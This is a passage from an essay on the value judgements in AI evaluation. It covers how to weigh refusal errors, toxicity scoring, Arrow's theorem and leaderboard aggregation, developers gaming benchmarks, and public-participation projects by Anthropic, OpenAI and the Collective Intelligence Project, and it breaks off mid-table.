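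These choices had consequences once developers began training models to score well. Johannes Welbl and colleagues, in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), found that simple methods could greatly reduce automatic toxicity scores but also made models worse at handling text about marginalized groups and text in their dialects. After strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained. A company that looked only at the toxicity score would have seen an improvement, even though the model had become worse at serving some of the people detoxification was meant to protect.

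A shared standard lets researchers compare their results, but Perspective was a poor one even for that purpose, because Jigsaw updated it over time and the same text could get different scores in different years. Luiza Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs from HELM's models with a newer version for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), and the models' ranking changed.

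### Value-laden metrics can still be good or bad

These value judgements don't make metrics arbitrary, because some conclusions hold whatever values people have, as long as they agree about what counts as an error. If model Z complied with 1% of harmful requests and refused 3% of harmless ones, it would be better than both X and Y however the two errors are weighted.

People can also agree on a choice while disagreeing about values. If 1% of requests are harmful, everyone who thinks one harmful compliance is as bad as fewer than 528 needless refusals should prefer model Y. One person might say 10 and another 200, but both would choose Y. Evaluators could publish the threshold at which the ranking reverses, so that readers can see whether their disagreement changes the choice. People can also give reasons for their weights, such as that a needless refusal matters less if the user can easily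 find the answer elsewhere.

Another common reply is that a metric is objective once its makers have stated its aim. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li accept a version of this. They think ethical and political values should inform researchers' choice of tasks and standards of validity, but that only considerations about truth should then decide how researchers evaluate the results. For example, a team that has decided to count one case of harmful compliance as heavily as ten needless refusals shouldn't change that weight because its preferred model lost.

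This is a good rule against cheating, but few teams state their aims precisely enough for it to settle everything. "Safe and helpful" doesn't imply any particular weight, and graders will keep finding borderline replies that nobody anticipated. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas argues that scientists can't keep values out of these later stages. In her view, values may influence how much evidence is enough but must not replace it. A grader may reasonably count a borderline reply about explosives as harmful because missing a real danger would be worse than a false alarm, but not because a competitor made the model. Stating an aim also doesn't justify it. If a company openly gave no weight to needless refusals, its users could still object.

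Perhaps evaluators could avoid weighing errors by reporting the error rates and letting others decide what to do. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made this reply to Rudner in 1956, arguing that a scientist's job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than to accept or reject them. In the example above, evaluators would publish all four error rates for X and Y. This is clearly better than publishing only the average, because a children's charity and a chemistry department could then apply their own weights.

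Reporting probabilities or error rates doesn't remove every value judgement. Rudner argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. In an AI evaluation, somebody has to decide how to count borderline replies before anyone can report error rates. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics who faulted Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion about scientists who advise governments. Her case is partly about the format in which advisers must communicate their results and partly about the difference between private and public decisions. For instance, an evaluator may privately think that a model is somewhere between "low risk" and "medium risk", but a government form might offer only those two boxes, so the evaluator would have to decide which mistake would be worse.

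In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) proposes a different way to leave the decision to others. She argues that evaluations should describe the values a model expresses instead of prescribing them, and she developed a benchmark for this based on the World Values Survey. This avoids declaring one country's answers correct, but someone must still choose the questions and a measure of distance. As the comparison of earth mover's distance with Jensen-Shannon distance showed, two reasonable measures can rank the same models differently. A hospital deciding whether to use a model would also have to add its own standard, because a purely descriptive evaluation doesn't provide one.

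### Is measuring value alignment circular?

LaCroix makes a more radical objection to measuring value alignment, which usually means making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. Developers train a model on an objective they can calculate, such as a score that predicts which replies people will like. This objective is a proxy for what the developers really want, which they can't write down completely. LaCroix argues that an evaluator would have to formalize the true goal before measuring how far the model falls short of it. But anyone who could measure that gap reliably could use the measurement to design a better proxy. This isn't possible for complex social and ethical goals, so he concludes that benchmarking becomes circular and that degrees of misalignment can't be measured, even in principle.

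If a company trains a model to score well with a grader and then tests it with the same grader, a high score mainly shows that the training worked. Using a different grader helps only if it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. Many researchers also haven't said what they are trying to measure. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of alignment papers, found that 79% of them neither defined nor described what they meant by "values", although 90% treated values as measurable.

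LaCroix's conclusion is too strong, because failing to define something doesn't prove that nobody can measure it. People can often recognize failures in things they can't fully define. A helpline counsellor can tell that a chatbot's reply would frighten a woman away from seeking help, even if the counsellor couldn't say exactly what makes a reply good. If ten counsellors independently reject 30% of one model's replies and 5% of another's, that's good evidence that the first model is worse at this task by the counsellors' standards.

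A good measurement isn't always a good training objective. A company might follow 500 patients for a year to see whether a chatbot's advice improved their health. That would be a useful check, but far too slow and expensive to repeat for each of the millions of replies a model produces during training. The company could also keep some of its best measurements out of training so that the model can't learn to exploit their weaknesses.

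These methods can show that a model fails in particular ways, or less often than another model, but not that it matches human values in general, partly because people's values differ. Such limited measurements are compatible with LaCroix's own practical advice, which is to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs, and to treat the decision to use it as one about inductive risk.

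A test can also avoid listing the correct values by checking only for consistency. *VAL-Bench* (2025) tests whether a model keeps a stable position when prompts present the same issue from different sides. Evaluators don't need to decide which position is right, so the test mostly avoids the charge of circularity. But a model with consistently cruel views could do well on it, and consistency isn't always desirable. Anthropic's test rewards a model for arguing opposite sides equally well on request, while a test that rewards a stable position could penalize the same model for contradicting itself.

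## How does combining scores or votes favour some people over others?

Suppose a city tests two chatbots with three groups of residents and measures how often each chatbot solves their problems. To choose between them, the city needs an aggregation rule, a method that combines many scores or votes into one result.

| | Group 1 (45% of residents) | Group 2 (45%) | Group 3 (10%) | Weighted by population | Groups weighted equally | Worst-off group |
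|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 80 | 80 | 30 | 75 | 63.3 | 30 |
| Chatbot B | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 |

Weighting by population counts every resident equally. Utilitarians, who seek the greatest total benefit, would favour this rule, which lets gains for many people make up for losses to a few. A would win even if it solved no problems for group 3, because its average would still be 72.

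Equal weights instead give each group the same influence, much as every American state has two senators. The rationale is that a small language community, for example, has as strong a claim to a working chatbot as a large one. Each member of group 3 then counts 4.5 times as much as a member of group 1. But the result depends on the group boundaries. If the city split group 1 into three districts with the same scores, A's average would rise to 70 and A would win, even though nobody's experience had changed.

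The worst-off rule compares the chatbots only by the group that each serves worst. It resembles a principle of the philosopher John Rawls, who held that social inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged, though Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions. Taken strictly, the rule would prefer a chatbot that scored 31 for everyone to A, which would leave 90% of residents much worse off so that the others could gain one point. A softer rule gives low scores extra weight without ignoring the high ones. The population-weighted harmonic mean does this, and A still wins by it, though only just:

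1 / (0.9/80 + 0.1/30) = 68.6

All these rules treat a score of 30 as equally bad in every group, which might be wrong if group 3 asked harder questions.

### Majority rule and the Borda count

Votes raise similar problems, even when every voter counts equally. Suppose three voters rank three models in the order A, B, C, and two voters rank them B, C, A. A wins by majority rule because it beats both B and C by three votes to two.

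The Borda count gives a model two points for each first place and one for each second place. B wins with 7 points, ahead of A with 6 and C with 2. Most voters rank A first, but the others rank it last, while nobody ranks B last.

The Bradley-Terry ratings that Arena uses also put B first if voters see every pair equally often. B finishes about 53 points ahead of A on Arena's scale, so the ratings predict that B would usually beat A, but B actually loses to A more often than it wins.

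| Comparison | Actual share of votes | Share the ratings predict |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

In both columns, A's two shares average 60% and B's average 70%. The averages match because the best-fitting ratings always reproduce each model's average win rate when every pair has the same number of votes. A higher-rated model also has a better predicted chance against any given opponent, so the order of the ratings matches the order of the average win rates, which is the Borda order.

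Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general version of this result. They study how developers train chatbots by pooling comparisons from many people and fitting one score to each possible reply. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as who is choosing. They show that with unlimited data and evenly sampled pairs, the fitted scores rank the replies in the same order as their Borda counts, so a developer who pools preferences this way is using a voting rule, even if no one chose it.

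Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10 units. Mentioning the grant has an average benefit of 1.2 units per user (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1), but 80% of users would vote against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

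Majority rule would make the same mistake, because votes don't record how much people care. No other way of counting them could reliably avoid it. If half of users prefer a reply and half don't, the votes would be the same whether the average benefit is positive (the first half gain 3 and the others lose 1) or negative (the first half gain 1 and the others lose 3). Asking how strongly people feel would add the missing information, but people could exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

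They propose estimating a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. They tested this on data in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. On a set of prompts designed to trick chatbots, a standard scoring model trained on all the data preferred a harmful reply to a safe one 25.1% of the time. A model that estimated ranges, and judged each reply by the bottom of its range, preferred the harmful reply 13.4% of the time. It was slightly less accurate at recognizing helpful replies, at 66.2% compared with 68.2% for the standard model. This method somewhat resembles the worst-off rule, because a reply that is terrible by one standard gets a low score however good it is by the other.

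### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that every method of combining rankings has a flaw of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), when there are more than two options, no method can meet all five of these conditions.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The method works for any combination of individual rankings |
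| Social ordering | The result is always a consistent ranking, perhaps with ties |
| Weak Pareto | If every voter prefers A to B, A ranks above B |
| Non-dictatorship | There is no voter whose strict preferences always prevail |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Voters' preferences affect the order of A and B only through how each voter ranks A against B |

Leaderboards that use Borda counts, average win rates or Bradley-Terry ratings break the independence condition. Suppose A's three supporters move B from second place to last. Nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B, but A now wins the Borda count with 6 points, against 5 for C and 4 for B. Voters can exploit this by pretending to dislike their favourite's main rival. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who rate replies for training have the same incentive. This is harder on Arena, where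 voters don't know which models they are comparing.

Developers can exploit it too. All five voters in the original example rank C directly below B, as they might if C were a slightly worse model from the same company. Without C, A would beat B by three votes to two, so the company could put B in first place just by entering C.

That trick depends on voters having different tastes. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, prove that entering copies of a model can help even when everyone has the same tastes, through the same kind of luck that rewards private testing of many variants. They propose asking developers to rank their own models and, whenever the votes contradict that ranking, giving all the models involved the lowest of their scores. This would make copies nearly useless, but it wouldn't stop the company that entered C, because the votes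 already rank B higher.

Majority rule meets the independence condition. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) notes that adding or removing other models can't change which of two models wins a majority. But majority rule can break the social ordering condition by producing a cycle.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treated metrics as voters and found many cycles in results from MMLU, the general knowledge exam. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and answer length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and answer length. Cycles like this appeared in 51 of the exam's 57 subjects. Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles, but adding one model can then reverse the order of others, which happened in 44 subjects. In world history, adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already in the ranking,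 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth.

Treating each metric as a voter also favours some users over others. Speed and length can together outvote accuracy, which would suit a company running a simple service on a tight budget better than a student who needs correct answers. Including four slightly different measures of accuracy would favour the student instead.

Arrow's theorem covers all conceivable combinations of preferences, but real ones are often simpler, so the theorem doesn't imply that every ranking is arbitrary. Gordienko and colleagues tried 3,486 combinations of models and metrics in all 57 subjects, and majority rule gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time. The figure was 81% for sets of three metrics in which only one measured accuracy. Where there is no consistent ranking or overall winner, they recommend publishing a shortlist, the smallest group of models that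 all beat every model outside it.

The theorem also covers only methods that use rankings. It doesn't apply to a plain average of scores, because scores also show how far apart two models are. If the city compared A and B by average score, adding a third chatbot wouldn't change which one ranked higher. But averaging requires points to mean the same thing in every group, and Arrow doubted that anyone could compare different people's benefits in this way.

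### Weighting questions by their effect on developers

Most benchmarks average their questions equally, which implies that every correct answer is equally valuable. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* that the weights should take account of how developers respond to them. They treat a benchmark like a bonus scheme, in which the designer publishes the weights and a developer then decides what to improve.

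In the simplest case there is one question, with weight v. The developer spends money on it until further improvement isn't worth the cost. This raises the expected score by xv and costs ½xv², where x is the question's improvability. Let w be the value to society of each unit of improvement, s the variance in the score that comes from luck, and r the developer's dislike of risk. The net benefit, counting the developer's costs and risk, is

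wxv − ½xv² − ½rsv²

and it is highest when

v = xw / (x + rs)

For many questions, the formula becomes v = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw. Here v and w are lists with one entry per question, M describes how improvable each question is and which ones improve together, and Σ describes the variances and how they are related.

A question should therefore count for more if improving on it is valuable and predictable and takes few resources. This can disadvantage people who are hard to serve. Suppose a benchmark has one question in English and one in Yoruba, and its designer values them equally.

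| Question | Value (w) | Improvability (x) | Variance (s) | Best weight if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.2 |

A plain average would count both questions equally, but the formula gives English four times the weight. To weight them equally, the designer would have to value progress in Yoruba four times as highly as progress in English. There may be good reasons to do that, such as Yoruba speakers having worse tools to begin with. But the designer has to account for those reasons when setting w, because the formula maximizes the total benefit regardless of who receives it.

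Haupt and colleagues estimated the three properties for questions from OLMES, a collection that includes MMLU and several other tests. For value, they used a survey that asked 1,500 American workers which tasks they wanted AI to do and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. Claude Opus 4.5, acting as a judge, matched each question to the five most relevant work activities. Under the assumption that the AI worked alone, only 6% of the weighted matches were to activities where workers welcomed AI both as a replacement and as a helper. More than a quarter were to activities where they wanted little or no AI.

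For each of the 52 mathematics questions in a sample of 317, some general-knowledge question was at least as good on both of the workers' measures and better on one. This also held on a smaller sample when either of two human annotators replaced Claude, the AI judge. But replacing Claude with GPT-5.2 changed the order of the questions considerably. The rank correlations between the two judges' results were 0.67 and 0.50.

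The finding also depends on whose welfare counts. The researchers chose to focus on workers' welfare and acknowledge that this leaves out students, consumers and scientists, among others. A student revising algebra, for example, might rank the mathematics questions first.

The estimates of improvability come from comparing small models that had received different amounts of training. For half of the questions, extra training on example answers was the cheapest way to improve performance. Where initial training on raw text was cheapest, improvement cost a median of 29 times as much. However, the example answers were all about mathematics, so they are a questionable guide to the cost of improving performance on other subjects. One question about performing tricks with trained dogs ranked 1,489th cheapest to improve out of roughly 15,000, but its plausible range ran from 194th to 13,373rd.

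Eight training runs of an even smaller model differed only in their random starting points. Their results on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a description, varied about three times as much as their results on MMLU, after adjusting for difficulty. A frontier model might show a different pattern.

The researchers use the estimates to find questions that look weak in some respect, not to calculate final weights, which is a more cautious use of such rough data. The theory is also less settled than the formula makes it seem. If two companies compete for first place, the formula has the same form, but the number that replaces r can be negative, and then it could be right to give noisier questions more weight.

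### Asking people what should count

*A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking* (Waggoner, 2026) proposes obtaining weights like w in that formula directly from the people with a stake in a system. Its framework, H-Bench, uses conjoint analysis, a market research method in which respondents choose between imaginary products that differ in several ways at once. Their choices show how much of one quality they would give up for another.

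H-Bench turns these trade-offs into weights for each metric and then combines the groups:

weight of a metric = Σ (group's importance × group's weight for that metric) / Σ (group's importance)

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two systems. System X scores 90 for accuracy and 50 for speed, and system Y scores 75 for accuracy and 85 for speed. Patients give accuracy 80% of the weight, and managers give it 30%.

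| Importance of patients and managers | Weight of accuracy | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% and 1%, roughly by number of people | 79.5% | 81.8 | 77.1 |
| 50% and 50% | 55% | 72.0 | 79.5 |

Y wins whenever the managers' importance is above 20%. Surveys can show what each group wants, but not how important each group should be. Waggoner mentions population size and institutional priority as possible grounds for setting importance, but leaves the choice open. The formula at least makes that choice explicit, unlike a plain average.

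H-Bench is an untested theory so far, and some details need work. It measures how much a group cares about a metric by adding up the values of the metric's levels, such as slow, medium and fast. Analysts often set these values to add up to zero, in which case every metric would get a total of zero. The usual measure, the gap between the values of the best and worst levels, would avoid this. H-Bench also updates its weights as preferences change, which keeps the benchmark relevant but means that a model's score could rise from one year to the next even if the model hasn't improved.

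### Publishing results without a total

Evaluators could leave the weighting to others by publishing each group's result and no total. HUMAINE's separate rankings by age, for instance, show differences that its overall ranking hides. With separate results, the city could see that A suits groups 1 and 2 and B suits group 3. If it could afford both, it could offer each group the better one, which would bring the population average to 78.8 and the worst-off group's score to 68. This would be fairly easy if the groups spoke different languages and much harder if they differed in income or religion.

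The main drawback, as with reweighting, is lower precision. If the city tested 1,000 residents and only 100 came from group 3, that group's score would have a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish 30 from 68, but not 60 from 68. A statistical model can make a small group's estimate more precise by using data from other groups, but the estimate then depends partly on people outside the group.

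Publishing scores for more groups also creates more false alarms. If two chatbots were equally good for everyone and the city compared them in 20 separate groups, it would have a 64% chance of finding at least one "statistically significant" difference (1 − 0.95²⁰). The worst-off rule is especially sensitive to noise. If a chatbot's true score were 68 in each of ten groups, with a margin of error of 10 points per group, its lowest measured score would typically be about 60.

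Developers could take advantage of this noise. Hays and colleagues assume that a developer benefits from coming first on any of several leaderboards, such as the one for cheap models. Each new leaderboard gives a developer another chance to win by luck. Entering copies of a model also helps more when there are fewer votes per pair of models, as there would be if a site split its votes by age or country. An evaluator can limit the problem by naming the groups in advance, recruiting enough people from each, and declaring a tie when the results are too close to call.

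Even with separate results, a city with money for one contract still has to decide whether a gain of 12 points for most residents is worth a loss of 38 for the rest. If the evaluator provides no total, a busy official may average the three columns, which gives the groups equal weight even though nobody decided they should have it. I think evaluators should publish the group results with their margins of error, along with totals under a few labelled weightings. As with the weights on errors, they could also report where the winner changes. If the other residents' scores stay the same, A has the higher population average as long as group 3 makes up less than 24% of residents. A neighbouring city where group 3 makes up 30% would then know that B has the higher average for its residents.

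## Does taking part in an evaluation give people power over AI?

The company that built a model decides what to do about an evaluation's result, however carefully the evaluator counts people's votes. People have influence over a company when it wants to please them, but they have power over it when it must act on their decision even if it would rather not. Preference leaderboards give voters some influence, because a high rating attracts customers. Critics argue that this influence isn't power, and that calling such evaluations democratic hides the difference between the two.

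### Narrow questions and unpaid work

One objection from sarin and Bao is that crowdsourced evaluations limit the kind of feedback people can give. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on pairs of replies, and contributors to OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, ranked replies and rated them for qualities such as creativity and humor. Companies can easily use such data to train models, but people can't use these votes and ratings to say that a company shouldn't sell its model to the police.

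sarin and Bao call this a "technocratic containment of democracy". They want room for discussion, which lets people form alliances and can reduce polarization, and also for dissent and disobedience. Some of the political theorists they cite reject consensus as a goal, because the search for agreement can silence people whose interests conflict with the majority's. On this view, a protest by the workers who label AI companies' data can be as democratic as a vote.

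They also object that contributors do valuable work and then lose control of it. Companies present these projects as a way to include people whom AI serves badly, but those people have to supply time and data to be included. Someone may then use the improved model against them. A model that has learned a minority dialect can help its speakers write letters, but it can also help an employer monitor what they say.

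Neither objection is based on a survey of contributors. Arena's visitors get free answers from leading models in return for voting, and many might consider that fair. But Arena has become a company worth billions of dollars, and voting doesn't give visitors a share in it or a say in how it is run.

Richer participation can worsen exploitation, because contributors do more unpaid work. sarin and Bao admit this, and think the exploitation will lessen only as contributors gain real power over how companies build and use models.

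Paying people would solve part of the problem sooner. Paying 120 people $25 an hour to spend 40 hours each discussing how to test a chatbot would cost $120,000, or about 0.1% of the $100 million a year that Arena was earning in June 2026. But being paid doesn't give people control. HUMAINE's paid participants, for example, had no say in what developers did with the results.

sarin and Bao also call for better working conditions, for tests of specific uses of AI as well as of models, and for the inclusion of people who face AI in prisons, at work and at borders. They acknowledge that their proposals are not very concrete, partly because they don't commit themselves to one theory of democracy.

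### Is benchmarking a form of oppression?

Benchmarks with answer keys give the public even less say. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that these benchmarks contribute to oppression as defined by the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. Of Young's five forms of oppression, they apply exploitation, marginalization, powerlessness and cultural imperialism to benchmarking, but not violence. They are concerned with researchers as well as users.

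| Form of oppression | What Branford and Kraft think happens | Some of their evidence | What remains interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Researchers work to raise scores on tests they didn't choose, and rich companies gain the most | OpenAI funded a mathematics benchmark that it then used to promote a model | Whether researchers get too little in return |
| Marginalization | Researchers with little computing power, or who study less common languages, get little recognition | Most popular benchmarks are in English, and elite Western institutions made most of them | Whether other benchmarks would bring these researchers more attention |
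| Powerlessness | Users have to trust scores they can't check, and researchers have to pursue them | Nearly half of 445 benchmarks came without evidence of validity | How much people rely on the scores |
| Cultural imperialism | One culture's answers come to look like neutral facts | Several datasets contain mostly Western places and male names | How far this changes the way models treat people elsewhere |

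The paper contains no new data and takes its figures from earlier reviews, one of which Kraft co-wrote. Its clearest example of a company's hidden advantage is FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The research organization Epoch AI used money from OpenAI to pay mathematicians to write the problems, and both kept the partnership quiet until OpenAI announced the o3 model in December 2024. They had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems. Branford and Kraft also quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who said the company's results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit".

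These cases show that companies can use benchmarks to their own advantage, but not that the companies oppress anyone. A rival that loses customers to a fudged score has been cheated, and Branford and Kraft accept that many people would dispute calling this oppression. They also overstate their case when they write that many prominent benchmarks do nothing except mislead the public and shut people out, since translated MMLU, despite its American content, ranked models almost exactly as Swedish professional exams did.

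Their account doesn't assume that anyone acts wrongly. A researcher may report results on a popular benchmark because reviewers expect it, and thousands of such choices keep the benchmark dominant. Young called harm that arises this way structural injustice. The philosopher Maeve McKeown calls such injustice avoidable when powerful organizations could fix it but don't, and distinguishes it from injustice that nobody in particular could fix and injustice that someone maintains on purpose. Branford and Kraft put benchmarking in the avoidable category. They have some support, since OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test, after finding that leading models had seen some of its contents. But a company that dropped every popular benchmark would make its models hard to compare with others, so larger changes would probably need an agreement among companies or a law.

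Young distinguished oppression, which limits people's ability to develop and express themselves, from domination, which excludes them from decisions. Domination is more relevant here. Branford and Kraft think a case could be made that benchmarking involves domination, but they don't make it because it would require a long account of the AI industry's political lobbying. What happened when companies asked for the public's views is more direct evidence of whether the public is excluded.

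### What companies did with the public's answers

Several projects have asked people for more than a choice between two replies. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes a 2023 experiment in which members of the public wrote rules for a chatbot. OpenAI began a grant program called Democratic Inputs to AI the same year, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a later survey. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reviews the largest project, the Global Dialogues.

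| Project | Participants | What they did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 US adults, recruited to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but only if they already knew about AI | Proposed rules and voted on them | Anthropic trained an experimental model on the rules with broad support |
| Democratic Inputs, 2023 | Ten teams with grants, which recruited their own participants | Tested ways to collect public views on AI | OpenAI treated the results as advice and formed a team to continue the work |
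| Collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English | Ranked and criticized replies to prompts that OpenAI had selected | OpenAI adopted some changes to its rules and declined or postponed others |
| Global Dialogues, 2025 | Over 10,000 people in more than 70 countries, through stratified sampling | Gave their views in six rounds of structured discussion | Companies and governments consulted the findings |

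All four are advisory, which puts them at about level 1 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale of public control.

### Anthropic's public constitution

A constitution, in Anthropic's sense, is a list of written principles that a grader model uses during training to decide which of two replies is better. The participants in the 2023 experiment contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on other people's statements, about 34 per person. They didn't debate the statements, so the process met only part of sarin and Bao's demand for deliberation.

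The organizers made many decisions that affected the outcome. The Collective Intelligence Project, which ran the process with Anthropic, removed statements it considered hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible, along with those about product features rather than values. One removed statement would have barred people with criminal records from using AI. The team then merged similar statements among the remaining 275, partly to keep the list close in length to Anthropic's own 58 principles.

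The voting software had found two groups of people with different opinions, and the team kept only statements with enough support in both. A statement that AI should put the common good before individual rights failed this test, and so did one that put individual liberty first. The public constitution therefore does not address this conflict, which divided the public, and something other than the constitution would determine how a model trained on it handles the conflict.

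About half the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The experimental model showed less stereotyping than a model trained on Anthropic's principles in all nine categories of BBQ, the test of social stereotypes. People found the two models equally helpful and harmless.

The participants thus had the most control over a model that wasn't Anthropic's product. Some of their work did reach customers. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had added a principle about disability rights from this research to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. But in January 2026 it published a new 79-page constitution, and the law professor Gilad Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, objects that the document doesn't mention the experiment and uses none of its lessons. It's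 hard to prove that Anthropic used none of them, because its staff and the public wanted many of the same things. Anthropic had never promised to follow the experiment's result.

### OpenAI's survey and its sequel

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. Before releasing a new version in February 2025, it ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people. In a larger project that August, each participant ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices, but did not have to read the Spec.

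To compare people's views with the Spec, OpenAI had an AI model rank the same replies according to the document. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time, and OpenAI concluded that they largely agreed with the Spec. That conclusion depends on how well the model applied the Spec. The model had learned from data on human preferences, so it might have ranked replies as people do even where the Spec gave little guidance. OpenAI acknowledges this problem.

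Researchers and an AI model then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. OpenAI was less likely to change rules that had more authority within the Spec, so the public had the least influence over the most important rules. OpenAI also didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the project, lists some of the results. OpenAI adopted a change that clarified that models may write political material for a broad audience about any politician or party. Many participants also wanted models to tailor political material more closely to its readers, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of mass political targeting. It postponed another popular request, erotica for consenting adults, until it had developed better safeguards.

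A sequel, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), published about 15,000 criteria for judging replies to 986 prompts. Survey participants wrote some of the criteria and rated others that the researchers supplied. A shorter version keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt. When 982 people ranked new replies to 140 of the prompts, they preferred the reply with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

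Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version loses minority views. In one prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The criteria require a reply to avoid personal opinions but also to affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones. A parent from a conservative religious community might not consider the second requirement neutral. Hitzig and colleagues describe the scores as a way to diagnose a model's behavior and warn that a higher score isn't always better. Participants helped write the test, but OpenAI decides how much weight to give the results.

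According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Public feedback is one of several sources of ideas, though OpenAI says this feedback has led to many changes.

### The Global Dialogues

The Global Dialogues reach far more countries than the companies' projects, but if their 10,000 participants were spread evenly over six dialogues and 70 countries, each dialogue would have only about 24 people per country. A percentage for one country would then have a margin of error of about 20 points. The results are better suited to finding worries shared around the world, such as misinformation, than to showing what Kenyans or Peruvians want.

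The Collective Intelligence Project says that Meta, the AI developer Cohere, and the British and American AI safety institutes used the findings to question their assumptions and plan evaluations. It doesn't name any decision they changed as a result. It also lists OpenAI and Anthropic among its partners and Google's charitable arm among its funders. These ties may make the companies more willing to listen to it, but they could make it harder for the organization to confront them.

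A separate project came closer to giving the public control of a test. About 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives defined political bias in AI, and the process produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging the replies. More than 70% of participants across the political groups agreed on what counts as bias. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own definitions for their tests of political bias, and they are not required to use the participants' definition.

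The Collective Intelligence Project acknowledges the gap between collecting views and having power, writing that "usable leverage remains limited". By 2027, it wants several governments and AI companies to build the Global Dialogues and Weval, its platform for public tests, into their decisions about releasing and buying models.

### Is good advice enough?

Participation can be worthwhile even if it gives people no authority. Samiksha's workers in India found that some models recommended Bangladeshi payment services to people in Kolkata, and fixing that mistake would help users whether or not the workers could force a company to do it. Many people who report a fault in a product want it repaired and don't want to govern the manufacturer. These are good reasons to ask for feedback, but not to call it democratic. A company could avoid misdescribing the process by calling it "consultation" and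 stating in advance who will decide.

Another reply is that experts should decide some matters. OpenAI's reviewers considered whether a rule could enable mass manipulation. Someone ranking four answers to a single prompt has little reason to think about that. LLMBase notes that participants may not fully weigh safety during a brief ranking exercise.

Experts have a stronger claim to settle factual questions than to decide trade-offs. They may know best how well personalized political messages work. But deciding how much risk of manipulation to accept so that a small charity can write separate leaflets for farmers and nurses requires a value judgement. OpenAI could have shown participants its evidence and asked them again, much as organizers of citizens' assemblies let members question experts before they vote. The company itself says people need more context and more time to deliberate.

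Perhaps people should exercise power over AI through elected government. Voters can remove a government and courts can enforce its laws, whereas nobody elected the thousand people in a company's survey. Abiri argues for public institutions on these grounds and cites a dispute in February 2026 over military use of Claude. The US Department of Defense demanded access for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic refused to allow use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Claude's published constitution didn't settle the dispute because it doesn't cover models for the military. Abiri admires Anthropic's resistance but thinks such questions shouldn't depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO".

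The same dispute shows why some people would hesitate to leave everything to governments, because the government wanted fewer limits. National elections also exclude most of the people affected. A Brazilian who uses an American chatbot has no vote in the United States, though Brazil's government can regulate what companies offer in Brazil. Trust in politicians is low. In the Global Dialogues, 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local representatives.

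Public panels can work with elected governments, however. A legislature could set up a panel and require companies to follow its decisions. Abiri suggests that the public could help draft principles for AI systems, public bodies could interpret them in particular cases, and the law could require developers to train their models accordingly.

### What would count as power

Whether people have power over an evaluation depends on who sets its agenda, who controls the data, whether the result is binding and whether anyone can contest it.

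| | Participation without power | Participation with power |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | People answer questions that the company has chosen | People choose the questions, including whether to release the model at all |
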